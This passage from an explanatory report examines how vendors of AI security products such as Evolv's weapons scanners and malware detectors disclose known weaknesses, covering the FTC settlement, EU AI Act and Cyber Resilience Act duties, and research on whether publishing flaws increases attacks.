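The FTC's main example was an October 2022 stabbing, in which one student attacked another with a seven-inch knife that the school's scanner had reportedly missed. BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* identifies the school as Proctor High School in Utica, New York, and describes the knife as more than nine inches long, perhaps counting the handle. Officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%, double the earlier rate according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector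 company used in Utah schools*.

The FTC's summary doesn't define that 50%, but it probably means that the scanner flagged half of the people who carried nothing dangerous. A school with 1,000 students would then have to make about 500 unnecessary searches every morning. If the figure instead meant that half of all alarms were false, the scanner would be doing far better than in Dorchester County, where more than 99% of alarms were false.

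In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to catch more knives. The company told customers that the scanner would still miss some, that false alarms would increase and that schools might need more staff. It also suggested that staff separate harmless items by hand, using conveyor belts or other methods. The FTC argued that these measures made the system more like the cheaper metal detectors it was meant to replace.

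A second charge concerned a favourable test report that Evolv had promoted as the work of a "fully independent third party". As Ferguson summarises the charge, the company didn't disclose that it had helped design the test, had worked with the testers to remove negative information and had sponsored lunches at their conferences.

The FTC's claims are still allegations, because the case ended without a trial and Evolv neither admitted nor denied them. The FTC needs only "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law before it files a complaint, so NBC Chicago's headline, which says that the FTC "finds" Evolv made false claims, overstates the outcome. Some of the underlying facts do have other support. The advertising is on record, the Utica superintendent confirmed the stabbing, and Evolv didn't dispute the test results when the BBC asked about them. No one has proved that the company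 meant to deceive its customers.

### What the settlement required

A judge signed the order on 5 December 2024. It is attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) and covers ten kinds of claim, including detection accuracy, false alarm rates and test results. Evolv may still advertise a detection rate if the claim isn't misleading and the company has reliable evidence for it, although EFF described the order as a complete ban on such claims.

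Evolv also had to let some schools cancel contracts they had signed between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023. The order excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after first using one. Most of the excluded schools had some chance to see how the scanners performed. The exclusions left few schools able to cancel. Evolv (2024) estimated that the right to cancel covered about 237 scanners, or 4% of those in use.

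Utica, the school district in the FTC's main example, apparently missed the window by a few weeks because its board bought the scanners in March 2022. Baltimore also fell outside the window because it signed its $5.46 million contract in 2024, while the FTC was still investigating, according to Government Technology.

Schools that cancelled owed nothing for the remaining years but got no refund, and Evolv paid no fine. The FTC had little room to demand more, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the part of the law the agency used here doesn't allow it to recover money. All five commissioners supported the complaint, but *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) argues that even the right to cancel exceeded the agency's powers. Ferguson accepted the right to cancel but thought it was "on the very edge".

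The order set the exact wording of the notice to schools. Evolv had to say that the FTC considered some of the company's marketing claims misleading and link to information about the case. The notice didn't mention knives, sensitivity or false alarms, so schools had to look elsewhere for the facts they needed to decide.

The FTC's complaint against Evolv included the charge that its scanner failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings. Evolv told the public that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". This is true in the narrow sense that the FTC sued over advertising and doesn't approve security equipment, but a parent reading the statement would be unlikely to guess that the complaint included that charge.

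### What has happened since

No school had cancelled by 21 January 2025, according to TipRanks' *Evolv Technologies Announces Layoffs and Resolves FTC Inquiry*, though schools probably had another two or three weeks to decide. Several districts said publicly that they were satisfied. Cera and Koppelman interviewed some of them, but a fund affiliated with their publisher held Evolv shares, and they found contented customers more easily than they would have in a random survey. A school might also keep a scanner it distrusts because it has already paid for it and can't afford a replacement.

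Evolv has continued to grow. In February 2026 it reported that more than 1,300 school buildings used its systems. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026) reports 70 new customers in the second quarter of 2026.

Investors obtained more money than schools did. Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026) describes a $15 million settlement of claims that the company had misled the market about its product, testing, contracts and accounting. Evolv's *Form 8-K* (2026) sets out a separate shareholder settlement, in which the company agreed to issue any required corrections to its marketing promptly and to have its board review compliance with the FTC order every year. The court gave preliminary approval in August and scheduled a final hearing for 21 October.

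### What Evolv knew and whom it told

The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, ran the test behind the second charge at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, in October 2021. NCS4 produced a 25-page public report and a 52-page private one. IPVM, a firm that researches security equipment, obtained the private report through a public records request and shared it with the BBC.

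BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reported that the scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs and scored 1.3 out of 3 for detecting them. IPVM gives a detection rate of 53%, slightly below the 58% that the BBC's figure implies. With only 24 walk-throughs, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 61%, assuming the walk-throughs were independent. Even a 25% miss rate is far from detecting all weapons, and IPVM reports that the testers had used one of the highest sensitivity settings. The scanner did much better with guns, detecting many types every time and one class of small pistol 92% of the time.

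The public report gave an overall score of 2.84 out of 3, and averaging almost hid the low knife score. It combined eight tests of metal detection, including the knife test, into a single score of 2.7, so the other seven averaged about 2.9. The overall score also gave the knife test no more weight than a test of whether the tablet showed an icon when it lost its connection.

IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* traces how the two versions came about. Evolv paid for the test, which cost about $20,000 according to two people familiar with the costs. After receiving a draft in December 2021, an Evolv executive wrote that the results "appear lower than expected". At least 14 drafts followed, and in one from January 2022 an Evolv employee struck out the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected".

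NCS4 replied that it had used tracked changes only to collect feedback, that the evaluators themselves approved changes to their comments, and that such exercises don't validate a product. The last point undercuts Evolv's use of the report as "third party validation". Evolv said it had never asked for changes to the scores, but IPVM published a message in which the company's marketing chief asked whether NCS4 could delete one of them. NCS4 kept that score.

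Evolv therefore knew about the knife results by December 2021 at the latest. What it told people depended on who they were.

| Audience | What Evolv told them |
|---|---|
| The public, 2021 | The scanner had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives" |
| The public, March 2022 | An independent test had given the scanner 2.84 out of 3 |
| Visitors to its website, until October 2022 | The scanner helped create "Weapons-Free Zones" |
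| Customers and prospective buyers who signed a confidentiality agreement | The full test report, including the knife results |
| School customers, 2023 | A new, more sensitive setting would still miss some knives |
| Investors, in the annual report for 2025 | There is "no guarantee" that the products will detect all attacks |

Utica seems to have learned about the weakness only after the stabbing. Its superintendent told the BBC that the district's investigation had concluded that the system "was not designed to detect knives". The BBC asked Evolv whether it had told schools about the test results, and the company didn't answer.

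Other buyers say Evolv was candid with them. The head of security for schools in Madera told Cera and Koppelman that the company had been open about what the scanner could miss at some settings. He still had law enforcement officers carry weapons through the machines before he was satisfied. The security director in Niagara Falls called the company "nothing but forthright". Evolv probably told some buyers about the limits, but what a school knew seems to have depended on whom it dealt with and what it asked.

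### Would disclosure have helped attackers?

IPVM wanted the public to know as much about weapons scanners as it does about surveillance cameras. Evolv objected that revealing a weakness in a scanner is more dangerous than revealing one in a camera, and that publishing the details would give attackers "a blueprint" for getting past security.

Evolv's argument is stronger for scanners than for malware detectors. A malware author can privately test a program on a copy of the detector thousands of times, while someone who carries a gun up to a scanner risks arrest on the first attempt. Knowing which weapons get through would therefore help an attacker, and using that knowledge takes no technical skill. Evolv also can't quickly replace the sensors in thousands of doorways. And if students leave their knives at home because they believe the scanner works, publicity about its failures could lead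 them to bring knives again. Evolv responded by showing the results only to customers and serious buyers.

This information would have helped schools. After the stabbing, Utica replaced the scanners at Proctor High School with ten metal detectors. The district could have chosen metal detectors in March 2022, before it spent $3.7 million on Evolv's system. The superintendent said that by the time the district understood the problem, it couldn't afford to replace the scanners in its other 12 schools. Evolv's contracts typically run for four years without a right to cancel, so a warning is most useful before the purchase. A school that still preferred Express could have planned for bag searches or tried several sensitivity settings first.

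Attackers would have gained less from a general warning. Staff in Utica later found knives on three more students, each after a report, and the students said they had walked straight through the scanners. Students who pass a scanner every morning can discover its weakness by accident. A visitor planning an attack on an unfamiliar arena would learn more from a warning, especially one that listed the weapons the scanner misses. The BBC left out the types of knife and any details about explosives but still published the overall miss rate, which was enough for a buyer to start asking questions.

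The evaluators had recommended "full transparency to potential customers". Evolv could have provided this confidentially, without publishing anything, which would have addressed most of its security concerns. Confidential disclosure still has drawbacks, because a buyer has to know that a second report exists, and parents can't question a school board about results they aren't allowed to see.

The deterrence argument is harder to test. In Prince William County, Virginia, the number of weapons other than guns fell by 72% in the first school year with Evolv's scanners, according to Cera and Koppelman. Students may have stopped bringing them, or the scanners may have missed some. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026), which deals mainly with camera systems, found little or no empirical evidence that AI weapons detection has prevented shootings in places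 such as schools. Even if deterrence were proven, it would be a poor defence of the claim to detect all weapons, because a school that believes the claim may give up searches that would have caught a knife.

### Overstating performance and staying silent

The FTC order deals almost entirely with exaggeration, which a vendor can stop without telling anyone where its product fails. The order does not require Evolv to publish detection rates, list the weapons its scanners miss or show schools the private test report.

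Evolv can therefore comply by making vaguer claims. Even before the FTC acted, it had changed "Weapons-Free Zones" on its homepage to "Safe Zones" and then to "Safer Zones", which can't be tested. In its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*), Evolv writes that its technology helps distinguish "many" weapons from "many" harmless items. This is more accurate than "all", but a school can't plan around it. The company still writes there that Express is designed to detect large tactical knives, but doesn't say how often it detects them.

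Under US consumer protection law, leaving out an important fact can be deceptive if the omission makes a vendor's other statements misleading. The charge about the supposedly independent test was of this kind. Because this duty depends on what the vendor claims, a company that promises little, as Trellix does when it mentions "inherent limitations", has little to correct. A general duty to volunteer known failures has to come from elsewhere, such as a purchasing contract or the disclosure rules in European law.

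A school can create part of that duty by asking, before it signs, how the scanner performs at the setting the school plans to use: how often it detects each category of weapon, and how many false alarms to expect. Evolv would need reliable evidence for its answer, because the FTC order covers statements made during a sale as well as advertisements.

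## What European law requires vendors to disclose

Under US consumer law, Evolv's duty to disclose depended on what the company had claimed. Two European Union regulations from 2024 impose duties even on vendors that claim very little. The AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. A typical malware detector falls only under the Cyber Resilience Act, while a model that identifies faces on security cameras can fall under both.

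Most of these duties don't apply until December 2027 or later. The wording is settled, but so far the European Commission and lawyers have interpreted it, not courts.

### What a high-risk system's instructions must contain

The AI Act calls the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name the provider, and a business or public body that uses it the deployer. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the provider of a high-risk system must give deployers instructions that include:

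- the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that it has tested and that deployers can expect
- any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect those levels
- any known or foreseeable circumstance that may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, including through foreseeable misuse
- where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people

The second item is close to a definition of a known weakness. NVIDIA fills in its technical limitations field voluntarily, but a provider of a high-risk system would have to supply this information. The instructions must also be "concise, complete, correct and clear". A regulator could cite this requirement against a phrase like Trellix's "inherent limitations", though none has yet had occasion to.

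Article 15 concerns the system's design. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and it must also resist outsiders who try to exploit its vulnerabilities. For the second duty, providers must take measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate", but they don't have to make a model immune to them.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial from non-adversarial robustness, and the two duties divide roughly the same way. Packing would involve both, because a false alarm on a company's own packed program is an error, and a criminal who packs malware to get it past the detector is exploiting a vulnerability.

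The Act doesn't specify how to measure robustness or how much is enough. Technical standards are supposed to fill in these details, but most are late. *Σε πλήρη εφαρμογή η Πράξη της ΕΕ για την ΤΝ*, the Cypriot newspaper Politis' summary of a European Parliament research note, reports that the quality management standard came out in October 2026 and that the others were still in development.

### Why a face model is inside and a malware detector usually outside

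A system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act or if it meets both conditions in the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*. The conditions are that the system is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and that the product requires a third-party assessment.

Annex III lists remote biometric identification but excludes systems that only verify that people are who they claim to be. In its examples, the European Commission treats stadium cameras as high-risk if the operator uses them after an incident to match faces against a database. It does not treat unlocking a phone or logging in to a bank with one's face as high-risk. It also excludes a camera at the stadium entrance that checks for banned visitors, because visitors actively step in front of it. The operator could therefore be entitled to a list of known weaknesses for one camera but not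 for another that runs the same model. Image filters for content moderation also fall outside this category.

Annex III has no entry for malware detection. The nearest one covers safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply. Recital 55 (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*) states that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page applies this to software that alerts an electricity network's security staff to intrusions or malware, and places it outside the high-risk category. Recital 54 (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya) similarly excludes biometric systems used solely for cybersecurity and data protection. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but aren't binding.

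A footnote in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limits recital 55 to critical infrastructure, so not all cybersecurity products are exempt. A cybersecurity component of another regulated product can still be a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property. The Commission counts both false negatives and false positives as failures.

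Suppose a hospital's infusion pump contains a malware detector that wrongly quarantines the pump's control software. If the pump needs a third-party assessment, the detector could be high-risk, though the same detector on an office laptop would not be. This is the Commission's interpretation and is not settled law. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the Commission's guidelines as a draft on 12 November.

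Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes an earlier Commission document under which AI cybersecurity components in internet-connected devices were expected to be high-risk. An amendment adopted in July 2026 probably narrows this scope. A product no longer counts toward the high-risk classification if it needs a third-party assessment solely because of risks other than those to health and safety. The amendment's examples concern radio interference, so applying it to cybersecurity is an inference.

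Antivirus software may also need a third-party assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act, but that law isn't on the AI Act's list of product laws, so the assessment doesn't make the software high-risk. It is therefore plausible that Trellix's products are not high-risk in ordinary office use, as the company states.

### The July 2026 postponement

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses in Annex III and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for regulated products. The stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

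Many systems will be exempt for longer, because a provider that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

A face identification system that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore reach private customers for years without the instructions that Article 13 requires. The rule may also discourage repairs, because retraining an old model to resist adversarial examples could be interpreted as a "significant change" that subjects the provider to every high-risk duty.

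### Antivirus software under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) addresses two main problems, according to its first recital, and one is that users lack the information they need to choose secure products. The regulation applies to products supplied commercially, including any of the manufacturer's servers that a product needs to perform one of its functions. It would cover both Cylance's detector and the company's scoring servers.

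Services that run entirely in the cloud generally fall under a different law, Directive 2022/2555. But the regulation covers a manufacturer's online service if a mobile app depends on it, so it might apply to Gmail's scanners because of Gmail's phone app. It doesn't cover free and open-source software that the maker doesn't monetise, which probably exempts Magika. A company that sells a product containing Magika has to meet the duties itself.

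The Cyber Resilience Act's annexes, collected in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII*, place software that searches for, removes or quarantines malware in class I of "important" products. The manufacturer may assess such software itself only if it fully applies recognised standards or certification schemes. Otherwise, a third party must assess it. Biometric readers for access control are also in class I, so a face login that is not subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties still gets some scrutiny under the Cyber Resilience Act. Firewalls are in class II, which always requires outside assessment or certification.

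From 11 December 2027, every product must come with the information listed in the European Union's *Annex II Information and Instructions to the User* (2024). This includes a contact point for reporting vulnerabilities, the product's intended purpose and security properties, the date security support ends, and the measures needed for secure use. The most relevant item is any known or foreseeable circumstance that may lead to "significant cybersecurity risks", which the regulation defines as risks with a high likelihood of an incident that could have a severe impact.

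### Whether an unfixable weakness is a "vulnerability"

Article 3 of cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act* defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition applies even if no fix exists. Read literally, it covers a malware detector's failures on packed files, which attackers can exploit. Article 15 of the AI Act supports this reading by listing adversarial examples under "AI specific vulnerabilities". The CVE rules are narrower and normally exclude ways around imperfect detection, but they don't bind European regulators.

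Manufacturers may not sell products with "known exploitable vulnerabilities", and every malware detector is known to miss some malware. Under a literal reading, each kind of miss would count as a vulnerability, and nobody could legally sell a detector. Regulators have ways to avoid this result because the requirement applies only "where applicable" and on the basis of the manufacturer's own risk assessment.

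Vendors might distinguish ordinary misses from a defect that lets attackers get almost any malware through, such as Cylance's bias towards one video game. A custom packer that encrypts the whole program is harder to classify, because it defeats static analysis in general, not just one vendor's product. The regulation doesn't make this distinction, so any vendor that relies on it is taking a legal risk.

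The requirement is also limited to "exploitable" vulnerabilities, meaning those an adversary could use effectively under practical conditions. A handwritten note that fools a camera would qualify, but a small L2 change that an attacker can calculate only with full access to a model on the vendor's servers might not.

The most important limit for customers is that manufacturers must publicly describe a vulnerability only once a security update that fixes it is available. This duty therefore never applies to a weakness that no update can remove, even if regulators agree that it is a vulnerability. The only other routine disclosure that could cover such a weakness is the user information in Annex II.

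### Reports of active exploitation

The regulation set 11 September 2026 as the start of a separate reporting duty, which also covers products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. The reports go to a national computer security incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users and, where necessary, explain how they can protect themselves.

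"Actively exploited" means there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the vulnerability without the system owner's permission. Neither Skylight's tests on its own machines nor the malicious PDF that researchers sent through Gmail with Google's approval would have required a report. If criminals used a similar bypass against a customer today and the vendor found out, the vendor would probably have 24 hours to report it. If every packed program that got past a detector counted, antivirus companies would be filing reports constantly, which is another reason to expect regulators to read "vulnerability" narrowly.

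### Who receives each disclosure

| Disclosure | Recipient | What it covers | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use (AI Act) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Tested performance and known circumstances that affect it | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Technical documentation (AI Act) | Regulators and assessment bodies | Evidence that the system meets the requirements | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
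| User information (Cyber Resilience Act) | All users | Known circumstances that may cause significant cybersecurity risks | 11 December 2027 |
| Exploitation report (Cyber Resilience Act) | A national response team, ENISA and affected users | Vulnerabilities that attackers are using | 11 September 2026 |
| Notice of a fixed vulnerability (Cyber Resilience Act) | The public | Vulnerabilities that a security update removes | 11 December 2027 |

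Some of the instructions for high-risk systems will also be public. Annex VIII of the AI Act requires providers of most Annex III systems to upload the instructions to an EU database that anyone can search, but it exempts systems for law enforcement, migration and border control. Attackers could therefore read the conditions in which a stadium's face identification system fails, while the same information about a police system would stay confidential.

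### What a vendor would have to write about packing

For a malware detector on office computers, the AI Act requires nothing about packing. Under Annex II of the Cyber Resilience Act, a cautious vendor could probably comply with a warning like this:

> This product classifies files without running them. It may fail to detect malware that a custom packer has encrypted. Use it with a product that monitors what programs do when they run.

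This warning is more useful than a reference to "inherent limitations", but the vendor wouldn't have to name a packer or give an error rate. It might even omit the warning by arguing that such packers are too rare to make an incident highly likely. False alarms are the effect of packing that customers are most likely to notice, but the law probably wouldn't require vendors to disclose them, because quarantining a harmless program is more often a nuisance than a severe security incident.

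If the same detector were a high-risk component of an infusion pump, Article 13 of the AI Act would require the vendor to disclose its tested accuracy and the circumstances that can affect it. The vendor would have to list packing among those circumstances, whether it caused false positives or false negatives. The vendor must also declare the detector's accuracy metrics, but the Act doesn't specify separate false positive and false negative rates, so a single accuracy figure might technically comply.

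### What a vendor would have to write about altered images

The provider of a face identification system would have to mention deliberate alterations, because CERT/CC's 2020 advisory makes them a known circumstance. It is much less clear whether the provider would have to report a result under the L2 norm. Article 13 requires providers to disclose the level of robustness they have tested, and a percentage without a norm and a radius would be neither complete nor clear. But the article mentions metrics only for accuracy, and a provider that never ran an L2 test has no figure to report. A regulator might reasonably prefer a test with printed glasses, since few people can edit what a stadium camera records.

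Under the July amendment, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions automatically counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 77* leaves the accuracy and robustness requirements unchanged. A provider could try to classify adversarial examples as purely a cybersecurity matter and point to its general security work. Even if a regulator accepted that, automatic compliance does not extend to Article 13, so the provider would still have to tell deployers about the weakness.

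### A use restriction that removes a duty

A company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general image classifier to identify people, legally becomes its provider. The amended law explicitly requires the original provider to tell the new one about "known limitations and failure modes", and makes breaches punishable by fines. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

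OpenAI's model card for CLIP lists every deployed use as out of scope. If a bare model like CLIP counts as an AI system, which is debatable, that statement is probably clear enough to qualify for the exemption. A developer who built a face identification product on CLIP anyway would then have no right under this rule to learn where the model fails, but would still have to describe those failures to its own customers. The exemption therefore gives makers a legal reason to write broad restrictions.

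## Does publishing a weakness reduce harm?

European law will soon require vendors to tell users about some weaknesses that no update can remove. Customers can use these warnings to protect themselves, but attackers can read them too. Researchers have tried to measure which group gains more when a flaw in ordinary software becomes public. There is much less evidence about machine learning models.

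### A simple model of harm

The harm done through a weakness over a year is

harm = attempts × success rate × loss per success.

If publication multiplies the number of attempts by a and the success rate by b, and the loss per success stays the same, harm is a × b times what it would have been if the weakness had stayed secret. Publication therefore reduces harm only if a × b is below 1. The table uses invented figures, with a loss of $20,000 per success.

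| Case | Attempts | Success rate | Successes | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weakness stays secret | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | $2.0 million |
| Published, a = 1.5, b = 0.5 | 1,500 | 5% | 75 | $1.5 million |
| Published, a = 1.5, b = 0.8 | 1,500 | 8% | 120 | $2.4 million |

Attackers respond the same way in both published cases, but harm falls by 25% in one and rises by 20% in the other because customers protect themselves better in the first. When attempts rise by half, publication reduces harm only if the success rate falls by more than a third.

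The size of *a* depends mostly on whether attackers already know about the weakness. Criminals have packed malware for decades, so another warning about packing should leave *a* close to 1. The amount of published detail also matters, because a working tool attracts people who couldn't have built it.

The size of b depends on whether a fix exists and how many customers use it. If a share u of customers use a fix that stops a share e of the attacks that would have succeeded, then b = 1 − u × e. A patch that removes the flaw has an e of 1, so it offsets a 50% rise in attempts once a third of customers install it. If the fix is instead a second scanner that stops only half of the attacks, two thirds of customers would need to install it. If attempts doubled, every customer would need that scanner to offset the increase. Publication can also raise b if attackers learn a method that works more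 often than their old one.

The model does not account for changes in attackers' targets or methods. Publication may lower the average loss, because a few skilled attackers with a secret method may choose valuable targets, while the amateurs who arrive after publication hit whatever they can. Attackers who adopt the new method may also drop an old one, in which case harm through this weakness rises more than total harm does.

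### When secrecy works

Cryptographers say there is no security through obscurity, but a military slogan from the Second World War warns that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, reconciles the two by asking how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. This gives four situations, and the table adds a machine learning example to each.

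| | Little help to attackers | Much help to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| **Much help to defenders** | Open source: error rates on common packers | Information sharing: the full details of the Cylance bypass |
| **Little help to defenders** | Public domain: the fact that neural networks can be fooled | Military: the secret key behind Gmail's defence |

According to Swire, secrecy works best against an attacker's first attempt. It works much less well when attackers can probe a defence repeatedly with little effort or risk and learn from each try, as they can with firewalls, mass-market software and encryption algorithms. Attackers can probe a malware detector in the same way if anyone can download it. Evolv's weapons scanners, like military defences, are harder to probe repeatedly, because each attempt to carry a knife through risks arrest.

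Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when a product has many independent users, nobody can inform only the friendly ones, and nobody can order users to install a defence. These conditions fit an antivirus company's customers well, but not Gmail, where Google can change the model on its own servers.

Vendors also keep secrets to stay ahead of competitors, a motive Swire treats separately in a follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. Outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart, since a vendor that hides poor test results can always say it is protecting its customers. The security argument is weak, however, if attackers could easily discover the withheld information themselves.

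Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubt that the lessons of software disclosure apply to AI research. They wrote after OpenAI delayed releasing its language model GPT-2 and called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics of the delay also drew on computer security, and two master's students published a copy of the model to show that withholding it was futile.

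Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would learn of a weakness without publication and whether they could exploit it. For defenders, they also ask whether a solution exists and how easily it spreads. Publication most helps attackers who have enough skill to exploit a weakness but not enough to find it themselves. Publishing code adds less skilled people to this group.

Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders, because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe expect many misuses of AI to be similarly difficult to remedy, because they exploit social habits that are hard to change. For example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief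 executive on the telephone, and people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore tentatively argue that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is about AI that criminals might use, so it applies only partly to flaws in AI that protects people. A malware detector is more like software than a lock because its vendor can send customers a new version in days, while Evolv's sensors are more like locks, which are slower to replace. But Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether a weakness is "baked into the fundamentals of the system". Susceptibility to adversarial examples is, so the detector's vendor can easily distribute an update but has none that removes the problem.

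Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. They argue that researchers should instead ask what rule they would want their whole field to follow. Skylight could fairly say that another firm might have found the Cylance bypass, but if every firm reasoned that way, none would warn a vendor before publishing.

### Attacks on software before and after disclosure

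*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) reports attacks on 14 honeypots, computers with no legitimate traffic that researchers set up to observe attackers. The researchers collected data in nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, and searched the traffic for attempts to exploit 328 randomly chosen software vulnerabilities. At any time, each vulnerability was either secret, published without a patch, or patched. Attackers tried to exploit only 44 of the 328.

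The researchers analysed the counts in three ways. The figures are changes in the average number of attacks per computer per day.

| Method | Publishing without a patch | Patching a flaw that is already public |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing changes in averages between periods | +0.74 | −0.48 |
| Regression that ignores how long ago the flaw or patch came out | +0.11 | +0.17 |
| Regression that includes the time since each event | A sharp rise, then a slow decline | A sharp fall |

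All three methods show more attacks after publication, but their results for patches differ. If the baseline is the raw average for secret flaws, 0.55 attacks a day, the first estimate of 0.74 more attacks a day implies that publication multiplies attacks by about 2.3, and the second estimate implies a factor of about 1.2. Publication would then have to cut the success rate of attacks by about 57% or 17% to break even. Even this range is rough, because nearly all of the 0.74 comes from three of the eight comparisons between periods, and each of those three has a standard error of about 2. The third method predicts tens of attacks per computer per day, although the raw averages are below one, so the direction of its results is more believable than their size.

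Honeypots also provide no information about b. Arora and colleagues note that they counted attempts and had no data on losses or on how many attacks would have succeeded against real users, so damage might have fallen while attempts rose.

Patches helped attackers. When a flaw and its patch were published together, the first attack came an average of 16 days later, compared with 40 days for flaws published without a patch. A likely reason is that attackers can see from a patch what the vendor changed. This harms customers who install the patch late.

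Publishing a weakness can also reduce harm by prompting the vendor to fix it sooner. Arora and colleagues reported in 2005 that vendors released patches sooner when a flaw became public early, and that they patched flaws disclosed by CERT/CC faster than others. Telang and Wattal found in the same year that software vendors lost market value when flaws in their products were announced, which gives them a reason to patch quickly. Faster patches protect even customers who never read the disclosure, provided they install updates.

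A second kind of evidence comes from real computers. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) describes a study, first published in 2012, of data from 11 million Windows computers that ran software from the antivirus company Symantec. The researchers took malicious files known to exploit particular vulnerabilities and searched the records for the date each file first appeared. If a file appeared before the vulnerability was publicly disclosed, attackers had been using the flaw while it was secret, which is called a zero-day attack.

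Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws that were attacked before they were disclosed, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and the longest for 30 months. Fifteen of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers in the study. After disclosure, between 183 and 85,000 more malware variants appeared each day, and Bilge and Dumitras report that the volume of attacks rose by up to five orders of magnitude.

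It would be a mistake to use the 100,000-fold increase as a value of a, and doing so would rule out almost any disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras counted different malicious files, not attempts or victims, and a criminal can produce many files by repacking one. They doubt that repacking explains the whole increase and think that criminals mostly reused proven exploits in other malware. The starting numbers were also very small. Attackers already had working methods for exploiting all 18 flaws, which might have spread without any disclosure.

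The study is also evidence that secrecy harms people. For ten months on average, a few attackers could use these flaws against a small number of victims who had no patch and whose antivirus software had no signature for the attack. Publication exposed many more people until they installed the patch.

Other findings suggest that publication leads to fewer additional attacks than a simple before-and-after count implies. Mitra and Ransbotham found in 2015 that even untimely disclosures did not seem to increase the volume of attacks. GreyNoise's *Ten Days Before Zero*, based on 103 days of internet traffic, reports that suspicious activity surged a median of 11 days before disclosure across 33 CVE entries. If attackers often know about a flaw before it is disclosed, part of the later rise in attacks isn't due to publication. However, GreyNoise sells this kind of monitoring, and some of the early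 traffic may have come from people testing for the flaw before they announced it.

Based on the software studies, publishing a weakness most likely leads to a moderate rise in attempted attacks, though the size of the rise could vary widely. The case for publishing therefore depends heavily on the patch.

### When no patch exists

The standard compromise for software is to publish a vulnerability after a deadline. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu model a coordinator such as CERT/CC that gives the vendor a protected period to write a patch and then publishes. In an earlier version, they concluded that neither permanent secrecy nor instant disclosure was best. The deadline is useful because the vendor can fix the problem before publication.

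A vendor can't patch the tendency of neural networks to misjudge altered inputs before it is published, so customers will still be exposed on the day of publication, however long the coordinator waits. Attacks may not decline later, either. Attackers lose interest in an old software flaw partly because fewer and fewer computers still have it, but every copy of an image classifier may keep its weakness until the customer stops using it.

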